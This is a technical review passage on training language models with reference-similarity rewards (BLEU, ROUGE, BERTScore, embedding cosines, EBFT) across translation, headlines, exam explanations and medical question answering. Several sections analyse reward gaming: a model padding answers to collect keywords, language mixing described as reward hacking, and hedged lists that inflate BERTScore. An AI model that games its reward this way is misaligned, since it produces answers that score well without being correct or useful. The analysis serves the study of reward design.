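Training with BLEU as the reward greatly improved the base models but made the instruction-tuned model slightly worse. Poor references can't be the reason, because SFT on them improved the instruction-tuned model. Most of the loss came from two benchmarks that test whether an answer obeys explicit constraints, such as a ban on commas. Simple programs grade one of these benchmarks, so a language model judge's preferences can't explain the drop in accuracy there from 76.8% to 69.2%. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions, however, the BLEU-trained model improved from 34.3 to 39.6.

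The instruction-tuned model was also the only Llama model, so the model family could still matter. But Chang and colleagues' BLEU reward improved a weaker Llama model, so the starting level is a more likely explanation. A BLEU run on the instruction-tuned Qwen models would have tested this more directly.

The last row of the table shows that a strong starting model doesn't make every comparison with a reference text useless. For that reward, a language model lists the points an answer needs to cover and picks out short keywords for each from the reference. Together these make up about 15% of the reference text. For each point, the reward is

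$$\frac{\text{LCS}(K_{\text{ref}}, K_{\text{out}})}{\max(|K_{\text{ref}}|, |K_{\text{out}}|)},$$

where $K_{\text{ref}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$ are the sequences of keywords found in the reference text and in the output, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. The average over all points is combined with the results of small programs that check length and formatting.

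The denominator matters because a model can otherwise raise its reward by writing longer answers, the same weakness that makes recall alone a poor reward. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote extremely long answers to include more keywords, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

### Overlap rewards for spoken questions

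In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025), Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues at IBM compared several overlap rewards on one task. Their models take a recorded audiobook passage and a written question about it as input, and generate a written answer. A language model generated the questions and reference answers. The table shows results for a model with 2 billion parameters.

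| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.74 | 56.66 | 51.26 | 53.01 | 91.17 |
| SFT | 40.88 | 65.13 | 61.50 | 64.64 | 94.15 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 68.56 | 64.88 | 68.48 | 94.45 |
| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.81 | 68.87 | 64.76 | 60.65 | 93.54 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 68.68 | 65.44 | 59.27 | 93.56 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 66.99 | 62.63 | 70.25 | 94.04 |

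Each reward produced the best result on its own metric, but training on BLEU generalized best to the other metrics. The BLEU-trained model came within a point of the ROUGE-trained models on ROUGE, while the ROUGE-trained models fell below SFT on both BLEU and METEOR. Only the BLEU-trained model beat SFT on BERTScore, which no run used as a reward. One possible reason is that ROUGE training encouraged shorter answers, which lose points under BLEU's brevity penalty and METEOR's emphasis on recall, but the paper doesn't report answer lengths.

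None of these rewards drove the other scores towards zero, the way training on METEOR did in visual storytelling. The questions concern a specific passage and the starting model could already answer many of them, which makes nonsensical answers less likely. But Elmakies and colleagues measured quality only by similarity to the reference texts, without human raters or a language model as a judge, so the four-point gain in BLEU over SFT doesn't establish that the answers were more often correct.

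The models' starting level mattered here too. On spoken question answering, for which the models had no earlier training, BLEU training raised the 2-billion-parameter model's BLEU by 17 points and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 29. On English-to-German speech translation, the same method added only 2.4 and 2.6 points, because both models had already learned to translate speech. SFT, which trains directly on the references, added 1.4 points for the smaller model and lowered the larger one's BLEU by 0.9, so reinforcement learning improved BLEU more than SFT did on this task.

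Training diverged without a KL penalty, especially on larger datasets. Elmakies and colleagues also tried putting the reference text in each GRPO group, as if the model had written it. This raised BLEU further in translation but lowered it in answering spoken questions, perhaps because the reference answers were too different from what the model would have written at that stage.

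## Sentence-embedding rewards for large language models, 2024 to 2026

After GRPO appeared in 2024, some researchers used it with rewards based on the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of an output and its reference text. They usually adjusted the cosine before using it as a reward, and they had to choose an encoder, the network that computes the embeddings.

### Building a cosine reward

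Texts on the same subject tend to have similar vectors even when they make different points, so raw cosines are often all high. *Shaping Explanations* corrects for this by subtracting a second cosine. The paper trains an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exam and explain each answer. The reward compares the model's explanation with a tutor's:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big(\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) - \cos(\mathbf{u}, \bar{\mathbf{v}})\big),$$

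where $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector of the model's explanation, $\mathbf{v}$ is the vector of the tutor's explanation and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is the average vector of a random set of texts from the dataset.

This subtraction can change which output ranks higher because the second cosine depends on the output, whereas BERTScore's rescaling preserves the ranking. Suppose one explanation has a cosine of 0.85 with the tutor's text and 0.70 with the average, and another has 0.84 and 0.60. The second explanation gets the higher reward, 0.96 against 0.60, although it is slightly less similar to the tutor's text. The reward discourages generic text that resembles every explanation in the dataset.

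The factor of 4 spreads the similarity reward over a range from about 0 to 1. It also determines how much similarity counts relative to the other rewards, which are 1 point each for giving the correct answer, using the required format and writing out some reasoning first. If similarity were the only reward, GRPO's normalization would cancel the factor.

The encoder has to suit the language and the task. *Shaping Explanations* uses a ready-made encoder with 600 million parameters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to adapt one for Tibetan in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They started from a network that already covered Tibetan and trained it on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences, so that translations of each other got similar vectors and unrelated sentences did not. Before using it as a reward, they checked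 on a small set of sentence pairs that it gave higher scores to pairs closer in meaning.

They also applied a threshold $\tau$ to the cosine $s$:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau. \end{cases}$$

They set $\tau$ near the model's score before reinforcement learning. Outputs that score below $\tau$ all get zero reward, so training ignores differences between them. Above $\tau$, the formula only stretches the range of scores.

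Zhang and colleagues' encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so it might give a high score to text that mixes them. They therefore added a simple script check, which gives 1 point to an output in a single language and 0 to a mixed one. The total reward is 1.5 times the similarity reward plus the score from this check. They call the check a hard constraint, but a mixed output can still score higher than a single-language one. For example, a mixed output with a similarity reward of 0.9 scores 1.35, while a single-language output with 0.2 scores 1.30.

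A threshold can also turn the score into a verdict of right or wrong. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, use such a reward for models that answer questions about images. Their score for an output is

$$S = \alpha S_{\text{cos}} + (1-\alpha)\big[\beta S_{\text{entail}} + (1-\beta) S_{\text{names}}\big].$$

$S_{\text{cos}}$ is the Sentence-BERT cosine similarity between the output and the reference. $S_{\text{entail}}$ comes from a network that predicts whether the two texts imply or contradict each other, and $S_{\text{names}}$ is the F1 overlap between their names and other entities. Writing "before" instead of "after" in the minister example hardly changes the cosine, but the entailment check could catch such an error. An output gets +1 if $S$ exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise.

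A reward threshold can prevent GRPO from magnifying tiny differences. If the threshold is 0.90, four outputs with scores of 0.91, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.93 all get a reward of +1, so they produce no update. But if the threshold is 0.925, the best output gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, even though the best scored only 0.01 higher than the next best. Yan and colleagues start with a low threshold and raise it during training. They also start by giving the model the beginning of the reference answer and gradually remove it, much as MIXER did for translation.

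### Explanations for exam questions

*Shaping Explanations* trained a model on 28 Italian textbooks, then used supervised fine-tuning on exam questions with tutors' explanations. Next, it ran GRPO for 1,000 steps, with six outputs per question. One run used the cosine reward, and others replaced it with ROUGE-L or a language model's rating of the explanation.

Three other language models compared the results by choosing the better of two anonymous explanations for questions in logic, mathematics and physics. The paper converts their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

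| Model | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1467 |
| Trained on textbooks | 1504 |
| Textbooks and SFT | 1485 |
| GRPO, language model's rating | 1481 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| GRPO, cosine and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO, cosine | 1554 |

On the usual Elo scale, the cosine version's 47-point lead over the ROUGE-L version means that the judges would prefer its explanation about 57% of the time. They would prefer it to the baseline's 62% of the time. Its 12-point lead over the version that combines cosine with ROUGE-L corresponds to 52%, which is too close to 50% to show that adding ROUGE-L did harm.

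The three main GRPO versions answered almost the same share of questions correctly (58.1% with the cosine reward and 58.0% with each of the other two), compared with 46.5% for the baseline. That is unsurprising, since all three also received a point for each correct answer.

The preference for the cosine version is modest, and no people took part in the judging. The ROUGE-L reward may also have had less influence on training, because the researchers rescaled the cosine reward to cover the range from 0 to 1 but left ROUGE-L unscaled. They acknowledge that components with different ranges can affect the total unevenly. The comparison doesn't include a GRPO run rewarded only for correct answers and format, so it doesn't show how much either similarity score contributed. The researchers also acknowledge that a model could game the cosine reward in unforeseen ways.

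### Tibetan translation and headlines

Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve a language model's Tibetan without damaging its existing knowledge. They first trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by SFT on 5,000 examples, then by GRPO on the rest of the data, which consisted of about 90,000 sentence pairs for translation between Tibetan and Chinese and 15,000 articles for headline writing. For comparison, they trained another copy by SFT on all the data.

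GPT-5.2 compared the outputs of the two finished models and sometimes rated them as tied. The last column shows scores on a Chinese reading test, which measures how well each model kept its earlier abilities.

| Task and training | BLEU or ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity | Preferred by GPT-5.2 | Chinese reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: short SFT | 39.5 | 0.559 | – | – |
| Translation: short SFT, then GRPO | 45.2 | 0.716 | 33.5% | 47.0 |
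| Translation: SFT on all data | 60.1 | 0.828 | 59.2% | 41.8 |
| Headlines: short SFT | 22.0 | 0.577 | – | – |
| Headlines: short SFT, then GRPO | 25.3 | 0.640 | 51.2% | 45.1 |
| Headlines: SFT on all data | 31.0 | 0.650 | 35.1% | 44.2 |

SFT raised embedding similarity more than GRPO did on both tasks, although only GRPO optimized it directly. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, SFT also raised BLEU more than BLEU rewards did. In headline writing, however, GPT-5.2 preferred the GRPO version despite its lower ROUGE-L, perhaps because good headlines vary more than good translations.

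The GRPO model also retained more of its ability in Chinese after translation training than the SFT model did. Zhang and colleagues credit the semantic reward, but GRPO used a learning rate one-fortieth of SFT's and made one pass through the data instead of three. A lower learning rate and fewer passes usually cause less forgetting, whatever the reward. An SFT run with equally small updates, or a GRPO run with BLEU and the same reading test, would have helped separate the two explanations.

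Another experiment varied the reward for translation.

| Reward | Embedding similarity after training |
|---|---|
| Cosine and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, cosine and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and cosine | 0.231 |

Without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, and cosine similarity fell from 0.559 before training to 0.231. Zhang and colleagues describe the mixing as reward hacking, in which the model exploits the encoder's tolerance of mixed text, but a model that exploits the cosine reward should end up with high similarity. Perhaps BLEU drove the change, or the training broke down. The natural test would be a run with the cosine reward alone, which the experiment lacks. Adding the cosine reward to BLEU and the language check unexpectedly lowered similarity slightly, which suggests that small differences in this table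 mean little.

### Choosing reconstructions by BERTScore

In these experiments, training at least raised the similarity score when the language check was in place. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a case in which training did not raise the score. When a language model reads a text, its internal state at the last word is a long vector of numbers called an activation. Zhao and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct texts of at most 64 tokens from that vector alone.

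Training started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The model wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. One version scored reconstructions using BERTScore against the original text. Another used a gist score, for which a language model answered a question about the text's overall meaning from the reconstruction alone, then graded its answer against the original. A third did the same with a question about a detail.

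| Training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Choosing pairs by BERTScore left BERTScore unchanged and slightly lowered both measures of content. Because BERTScore didn't rise, this run can't show how raising it would have affected the content. The gist run is better evidence, since its reconstructions preserved more information while their BERTScore fell. BERTScore was a poor guide to which partly correct reconstructions preserved more, although a perfect reconstruction would score highest on every measure.

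The gist and detail runs had an advantage because the same language model, asked the same kind of question, supplied both the training reward and the test score. In a longer experiment that combined gist, detail and a count of matching names and numbers, four rounds of DPO raised one model's gist score from 0.346 to 0.625, but the share of its outputs that consisted largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

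### When a prompt has several good answers

A cosine reward can favor vague answers when good answers differ from one another. Suppose users ask for a new hobby, and half of the reference texts recommend chess while the other half recommend rock climbing, with simplified embeddings of (1, 0) for chess and (0, 1) for climbing. The policy can't predict which reference text will be used, so recommending chess scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Climbing also averages 0.5. But a vague answer such as "find an activity that you enjoy" scores 0.71 every time if its embedding lies halfway between the two, at (0.71, 0.71).

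In general, let $\mathbf{m}$ be the average of the reference texts' vectors, each scaled to length 1. An output with vector $\mathbf{u}$, also of length 1, has an expected reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v})] = \mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{m},$$

which is highest when $\mathbf{u}$ points in the same direction as $\mathbf{m}$. The reward therefore favors whatever text lies closest to the average direction of the good answers, whether or not it is a good answer itself. With $k$ equally common answers at right angles to one another, each earns $1/k$ on average and a text in the middle earns $1/\sqrt{k}$. For ten answers, that is 0.10 against 0.32.

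Real answers to the same question are much more alike. If the chess and climbing answers had a cosine of 0.8, each would score 0.90 on average and the vague answer would score 0.95. But GRPO's normalization makes this smaller gap just as important. In a group containing all three answers, the vague one gets an average advantage of +0.33 when the two specific answers have a cosine of 0, and +0.38 when their cosine is 0.8. Each specific answer gets −0.16 in the first case and −0.19 in the second.

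SFT doesn't have this problem. Its loss is lowest when the model recommends chess half the time and climbing half the time, and it never raises the probability of a vague answer that is absent from the reference texts. A KL penalty would limit how far a cosine reward could pull the model towards the middle, but wouldn't remove the pull. The subtraction in *Shaping Explanations* doesn't remove it either, because it penalizes resemblance to the whole dataset, not to the average of the good answers to one prompt.

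How much this matters in practice depends on what text lies in the middle. An answer that recommends both chess and climbing might also lie there, and might be better than an answer that recommends only one. The explanation and Tibetan experiments don't measure whether their models became vaguer.

### Matching the average instead

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, use embeddings in a way that avoids the pull towards the middle, at least in principle. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), compares the average vector of the policy's outputs with the average vector of the reference texts. Writing $\phi(y)$ for the vector of a text $y$, the loss for one prompt is

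$$L = \big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta}[\phi(\hat{y})] - \mathbb{E}_{y}[\phi(y)] \,\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is an output and $y$ is a reference text. In the hobby example, the reference texts average (0.5, 0.5). A policy that recommends each hobby half the time has the same average, so its loss is zero. One that always gives the vague answer has a loss of 0.09, and one that always recommends chess has a loss of 0.5.

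To turn this loss into a reward, write $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the average vector of the policy's outputs and $\mathbf{m}$ for that of the reference texts, and expand the square:

$$\|\boldsymbol{\mu} - \mathbf{m}\|^2 = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 - 2\boldsymbol{\mu}^\top \mathbf{m} + \|\mathbf{m}\|^2.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. Reducing the other two by policy gradient gives each output the reward

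$$r(\hat{y}) = 2\,\phi(\hat{y})^\top \phi(y) - 2\,\phi(\hat{y})^\top \boldsymbol{\mu},$$

which is the formula that Jelassi and colleagues derive. One reference text $y$ per prompt is enough, because using it in place of the average $\mathbf{m}$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the vectors have length 1, the first term is twice the ordinary cosine reward. The second term subtracts the output's similarity to what the policy usually writes, so an output loses value as the policy repeats it.

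The table applies this reward to the hobby example, averaged over the two reference texts.

| What the policy writes now | Reward for chess | Reward for climbing | Reward for the vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chess | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Always the vague answer | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.59 |
| Chess and climbing equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always recommends chess learns to recommend climbing, and one that always gives the vague answer learns to be specific. Once a policy recommends the two hobbies equally often, all the rewards are equal and training stops changing it. An ordinary cosine reward stays at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71 in every row.

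### How the method works in practice

The version that Jelassi and colleagues trained takes its vectors from a frozen copy of the language model itself instead of a separate sentence encoder. The copy processes the prompt and the output together, and the method joins its internal states at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its depth. During training, the model is given a reference text up to some point, generates only the next eight tokens (four in translation), and gets a reward for their similarity to the real continuation. It repeats this from many points in the same text. Most of the model's input during training is therefore reference text, as in the early stages of MIXER.

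The method also "whitens" the vectors, rescaling them so that a few dominant directions don't determine the result. With only four outputs per prompt and vectors thousands of numbers long, whitening has a surprising side effect, which the paper works out: any two outputs that differ end up at right angles. The term against repetition is then zero for every output that is unique within its group. If $k$ of the $n$ outputs are identical, each of them loses

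$$\frac{2(1 - 1/k)}{1 - 1/n},$$

which for $n = 4$ is 1.33, 1.78 or 2 points when two, three or four outputs coincide. So the implemented penalty applies only to exact duplicates, and four slightly different vague answers would escape it. Among outputs of four to eight tokens, exact duplicates are probably common enough for the term to matter.

Jelassi and colleagues tested the term by halving or removing it and tracking the SFT loss on held-out texts, which measures how much probability the model gives to what people wrote. With no SFT loss in training, either change made this held-out loss rise during training, while the full reward lowered it. Removing the term also made code slightly worse and translations clearly worse. These results fit the argument that a cosine reward alone pulls a model away from the variety in its reference texts. Adding the SFT loss with a weight of 0.1 prevented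 the rise, so SFT can partly replace the term.

### Results on coding and translation

For coding, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. For translation, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100,000 sentence pairs. They compared EBFT with SFT and with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward was based on passing a set of tests for coding and on BLEU for translation. The table gives each method's best results. The coding column shows the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across three benchmarks.

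| Training | Problems solved | Held-out loss, code | COMET | BLEU | Held-out loss, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 0.338 | 64.4 | 7.4 | 1.870 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 0.289 | 71.7 | 16.0 | 1.782 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 0.207 | 72.5 | 18.2 | 1.670 |
| SFT, then EBFT | 53.4% | 0.190 | 73.4 | 18.5 | 1.671 |
| Tests or BLEU as reward | 53.5% | 0.774 | 69.7 | 17.6 | 2.454 |
| SFT, then tests or BLEU | 52.4% | 0.389 | 72.4 | 19.5 | 2.311 |

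The coding result is the stronger one because programs are judged by whether they pass tests, regardless of how they look. EBFT never used the tests in training, yet its model solved slightly more problems than the one trained on them. When trained on raw Python files without questions or tests, EBFT's model solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 50.4% for SFT. Larger models improved too. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from about 55% to 69% on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks.

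EBFT also reached a lower held-out loss than SFT on the coding questions, although SFT directly minimizes that loss on its training texts. EBFT's loss was lower even when its training objective included no SFT loss (about 0.25 against 0.289).

In translation, EBFT's lead over SFT comes almost entirely from one of three test sets, which consists of Reddit comments full of slang and typing errors. There it raised COMET from 70.3 to 73.7. On news and general text it did slightly worse than SFT (74.0 against 74.7), and on film subtitles the two were level. The model trained first with SFT and then with BLEU as the reward reached the highest BLEU but not the highest COMET, as in *MT-R1-Zero*. Some of the BLEU-trained models' outputs began with a reasonable French translation and then added versions labelled as Portuguese. One output dropped a negation, turning "no more available rooms" into "more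 rooms". The paper has no human ratings of the translations.

Some of the gains may come from having the model write short continuations and comparing them with the real text by almost any measure that tells different texts apart, rather than from comparing meaning. When Jelassi and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with a network of random weights, which has learned nothing about language, results on code were only modestly worse. Using a larger and more capable network to compute the vectors made little difference. Removing the whitening, or averaging the vectors over all tokens instead of taking the last one, hurt results more than using random weights did.

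That practice is slow. One pass through the coding data took about 36 hours for EBFT, with unoptimized code, and half an hour for SFT.

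## Similarity to a reference as a reward for reasoning, 2025 and 2026

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. This text, the *reasoning trace*, usually goes between one pair of markers and the final answer between another. In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so the reward can ignore the wording. Many medical questions have no such checker. For example, the answer to a question about what a scan shows is a phrase or a sentence, which can be correctly worded in many ways.

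Researchers have filled this gap with the overlap and embedding scores used in translation and summarization. Most apply them only to the final answer. Others compare the reasoning trace with a reference trace or a list of facts it should mention.

### A wrong answer that outscores a correct one

Suppose the reference answer to a question about a chest X-ray is "left lower lobe pneumonia". The output "right lower lobe pneumonia" names the wrong lung but shares three of its four words with the reference. Another output, "infection at the base of the left lung", is a fair description of the reference diagnosis, but only one of its eight words, "left", appears in the reference.

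| Answer | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 (F1) | Advantage in a group of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| right lower lobe pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.75 | +1 |
| infection at the base of the left lung | 0.13 | 0.17 | −1 |

GRPO therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. Adding an output that matches the reference exactly doesn't fully fix this. With ROUGE-1 as the reward, the exact match gets an advantage of +1.03, the answer naming the wrong lung gets +0.32, and the correct paraphrase gets −1.35.

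The paraphrase causes the problem. If all outputs use the reference's wording and differ only in "left" or "right", the correct ones score 1 and the wrong ones score 0.75, so training favors the correct answer. An overlap reward is therefore safest when the policy already words its answers as the references do. Medical question answering is fairly close to this case, because many reference answers are only a few words long and the instructions often forbid explanations.

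### Mixing BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called MedCCO to answer questions about medical images. About half of its 27,000 training questions are closed, with a yes-or-no answer or a list of options, and earn 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rest are open, with reference answers that average about five tokens. Their reward is

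$$R = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\text{BLEU-1} + \text{ROUGE-1}) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{BERTScore}, \qquad \lambda = 0.7.$$

BERTScore is meant to recognize answers that mean the same thing in different words, but the correct pneumonia paraphrase still scores lower than the wrong answer. The overlap terms put the wrong answer 0.42 ahead, and BERTScore can reduce that lead by at most 0.3.

Training starts from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, and applies GRPO to the closed questions first and then to the open ones, with ten outputs per question. The table shows accuracy on closed questions only, which doesn't depend on the similarity score. "Same sources" means test questions from the three datasets used in training, and "other sources" means the average over five other tests.

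| Training | Same sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.1 | 48.5 |
| SFT | 79.2 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.5 | 49.0 |
| GRPO, closed and open questions together | 77.5 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, closed questions, then open | 79.5 | 54.2 |

The last two rows suggest that practice on open questions with a similarity reward helped the model answer closed ones. But one test, Quilt-VQA, accounts for about 85% of the joint version's average lead over ordinary GRPO and about three-quarters of the two-stage version's. On this set of questions about tissue slides, ordinary GRPO reached 50.2%, joint training 67.2% and the two-stage version 69.4%. The paper describes the ordinary GRPO run as using both kinds of question, but its ablation table lists the joint runs separately, so it is unclear what the ordinary run trained on.

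For open questions, the test score is the same mixture as the reward, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Even by that measure, SFT scored higher than MedCCO on PathVQA, a pathology dataset (33.6 against 29.6). MedCCO scored higher on SLAKE, a radiology dataset (65.7 against 50.8), and much higher on the open questions in Quilt-VQA, which neither model had trained on (39.3 against 8.9). The starting model scored 29.0 on those questions, so SFT had badly damaged its ability to answer unfamiliar questions in the expected form.

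In SLAKE, the reference answer to "How was the image taken?" is "CT" in some cases and "axial" in others. Both can be true of the same image, but an overlap reward gives the model nothing for the one that doesn't match the reference. Rui and colleagues had a larger model rewrite such questions to ask for the level of detail in the reference answer. This raised the joint run's accuracy from 73.6 to 77.5 on the same sources and from 51.8 to 53.0 on the others.

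They attribute the benefit of two-stage training to a conflict between rewards, arguing that right-or-wrong rewards produce sharper updates than continuous ones. GRPO's normalization should remove most of that difference, since it gives every group with unequal rewards the same spread of advantages. A likelier source of conflict is that nearly every open question produces an update, while some closed ones don't. No run replaced the mixture with one of its parts or with a strict match, so the results don't show which part was useful.

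### Similarity for the answer, a judge for the reasoning

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same answer reward, with weights of 25% on each overlap score and 50% on BERTScore. Its test is more informative because GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer was correct. Those judgments matched a medical student's on 86% of 600 answers.

Their total reward also includes a score for the trace. GPT-5-mini marks each sentence of the trace as valid if it agrees with a reference explanation or helps to reach the reference answer, and the score is the share of valid sentences. The total also includes the answer reward and a penalty for traces with fewer than four or more than ten sentences.

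Ordinary GRPO with this reward raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks by 1.9 to 2.8 points on four models, while SFT changed it by less than half a point. But the gains depended heavily on which model judged the sentences. The table compares GPT-5-mini with Med-PRM, a medical judge without access to the image. Both columns use the same similarity reward for the answer.

| Model | Start | SFT | GRPO, GPT-5-mini as step judge | GRPO, Med-PRM as step judge |
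|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 23.4 | 23.6 | 26.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct, 8 billion | 26.8 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 23.6 |

With the weaker judge, one model barely improved and the other lost three points. So the similarity reward did not guarantee a gain, and much of the improvement with the stronger judge probably came from good judgments about the reasoning. But a poor judge can make a model worse, and Jung and colleagues didn't train a model on the similarity reward alone.

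Their own method, MRPO, also uses the similarity score to decide which traces need correcting. An answer counts as correct if it scores above 0.6. If it falls short, training penalizes the invalid sentences in its trace, with the heaviest penalty on the earliest ones. For a trace of $K$ sentences, an invalid sentence at position $k$ gets the advantage

$$-\exp\!\Big(1 - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\Big)\,|A|,$$

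where $A$ is the output's ordinary GRPO advantage. The penalty is 2.7 times $|A|$ for the first sentence and falls to $|A|$ for the last. Jung and colleagues put more weight on early mistakes because they had found that traces which went wrong early were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

In the pneumonia example, the threshold gets both answers wrong. "Right lower lobe pneumonia" earns 0.375 from the overlap terms, so it passes if its BERTScore is above 0.45, which is likely for a phrase that differs in one word. The paraphrase earns 0.07 from overlap and would need an impossible BERTScore of 1.05. The judge reduces the effect of both errors. Its instructions specifically mention findings on the wrong side of the body, so it should mark down the trace that led to "right". Valid sentences in the paraphrase's trace still get a positive advantage of $|A|$, even though the answer counts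 as incorrect.

MRPO improved on ordinary GRPO by a further 0.4 to 1.1 points. Each setting was trained only once, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

### BERTScore alone on a small dataset

Pham and Ngo (2025), in *RARL*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 716 medical images with questions. They compared open answers with the references using only BERTScore, and added points for format, length and, in a later version, reasoning. The paper gives no formula for the reasoning reward. The length reward is 0.001 per token, up to 1, so a 500-token answer gets half a point whatever it contains.

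On their own test set of 150 questions, before they added the reasoning reward, people judged 62.8% of the reward-trained model's final answers correct, compared with 60.8% of the SFT model's, a difference of about three questions. GPT-4o mini's judgments favored the SFT model. The gap was much wider on datasets that neither model had trained on. On VQA-RAD, a radiology dataset, GPT-4o mini graded 43.9% of the reward-trained model's answers as correct and 26.2% of the SFT model's. On VQA-Med 2019, the figures were 49.8% and 13.8%.

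Those comparisons don't include the model's scores before training. In Rui and colleagues' results, SFT lowered some scores on unfamiliar data well below their starting level, so a wide gap between SFT and training with the reward may reflect harm from SFT as well as benefit from the reward.

One of Pham and Ngo's examples also shows a hedged answer. Asked which disease appears in the right lung, the model replied "pneumonia, lung cancer and other lung diseases", while the reference answer was "Pneumonia". BERTScore's recall for this reply should be close to 1, since the reply contains the one reference word. The extra diseases lower only precision, and related terms such as "lung cancer" will still partly match "pneumonia". The score would therefore greatly overstate how useful the list is to a doctor.

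### A collapse under BLEU

The mixtures in these experiments kept training stable. In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to reward open medical answers and reported a "catastrophic training collapse" once the model failed to find outputs with higher rewards.

Their example of the problem is a question about the weight of a fetus relative to the placenta. The reference answer is a full sentence saying that the ratio at the end of pregnancy "is typically about 6:1". The model answered "6:01", the right ratio written oddly, and got a BLEU score of 0.01.

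Even a correct answer of "6:1" would have scored close to zero. If the ratio counts as one word, the reference has 20 words and the answer has one, so the brevity penalty alone multiplies the score by $e^{1-20}$, or about six billionths. The model had learned to put short answers between its answer markers, but most references in this dataset were sentences. Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained models, which improved at following instructions, wrote full answers that could match their references in length.

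Med-U1 replaced BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and a score it calls exact match, and counted an answer as correct if the average passed 0.5. It also tried each score alone, with thresholds of 0.4 for ROUGE-L and 0.7 for exact match. Correct answers earned +1 and incorrect ones −1.

ROUGE-L doesn't solve the length problem either. "6:1" scores 0.10 against the full sentence and would count as wrong. "The ratio of the fetus to the placenta is about 3:1" shares ten of its eleven words with the reference, in the same order, so it scores 0.65 and would count as correct under the ROUGE-L threshold.

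The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on open questions.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | "Exact match" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.2 | 52.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.3 | 61.5 |
| Exact match | 24.1 | 61.8 |
| Average of the two | 39.7 | 69.8 |

Training on the average did nearly as well on ROUGE-L as training on ROUGE-L alone, and much better on the other score, "exact match". That score can't require an answer to be identical to the reference, because if 61.8% of answers were identical, the average ROUGE-L would be at least 61.8, not 24.1. It probably gives credit for individual matching words, which would make this a comparison between two overlap scores. No person or language model judged whether the open answers were correct.

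Med-U1 also improved at multiple-choice questions and medical calculations, but those gains are little evidence about ROUGE because the rewards for these tasks came from checking the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 22.7% to 57.6% on MedCalc-Bench, a test of calculations such as how much fluid a patient needs.

### Supervised fine-tuning before the reward

In the earlier translation and summarization systems, reinforcement learning usually started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A modern language model can already answer most questions in some form, so it may not need SFT first.

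Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone gave steadier and higher accuracy on medical calculations than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They suggest that SFT taught the model medical terms but interfered with its general reasoning. They report no BLEU run that started from an SFT model, so their experiments don't show whether SFT would have prevented the collapse.

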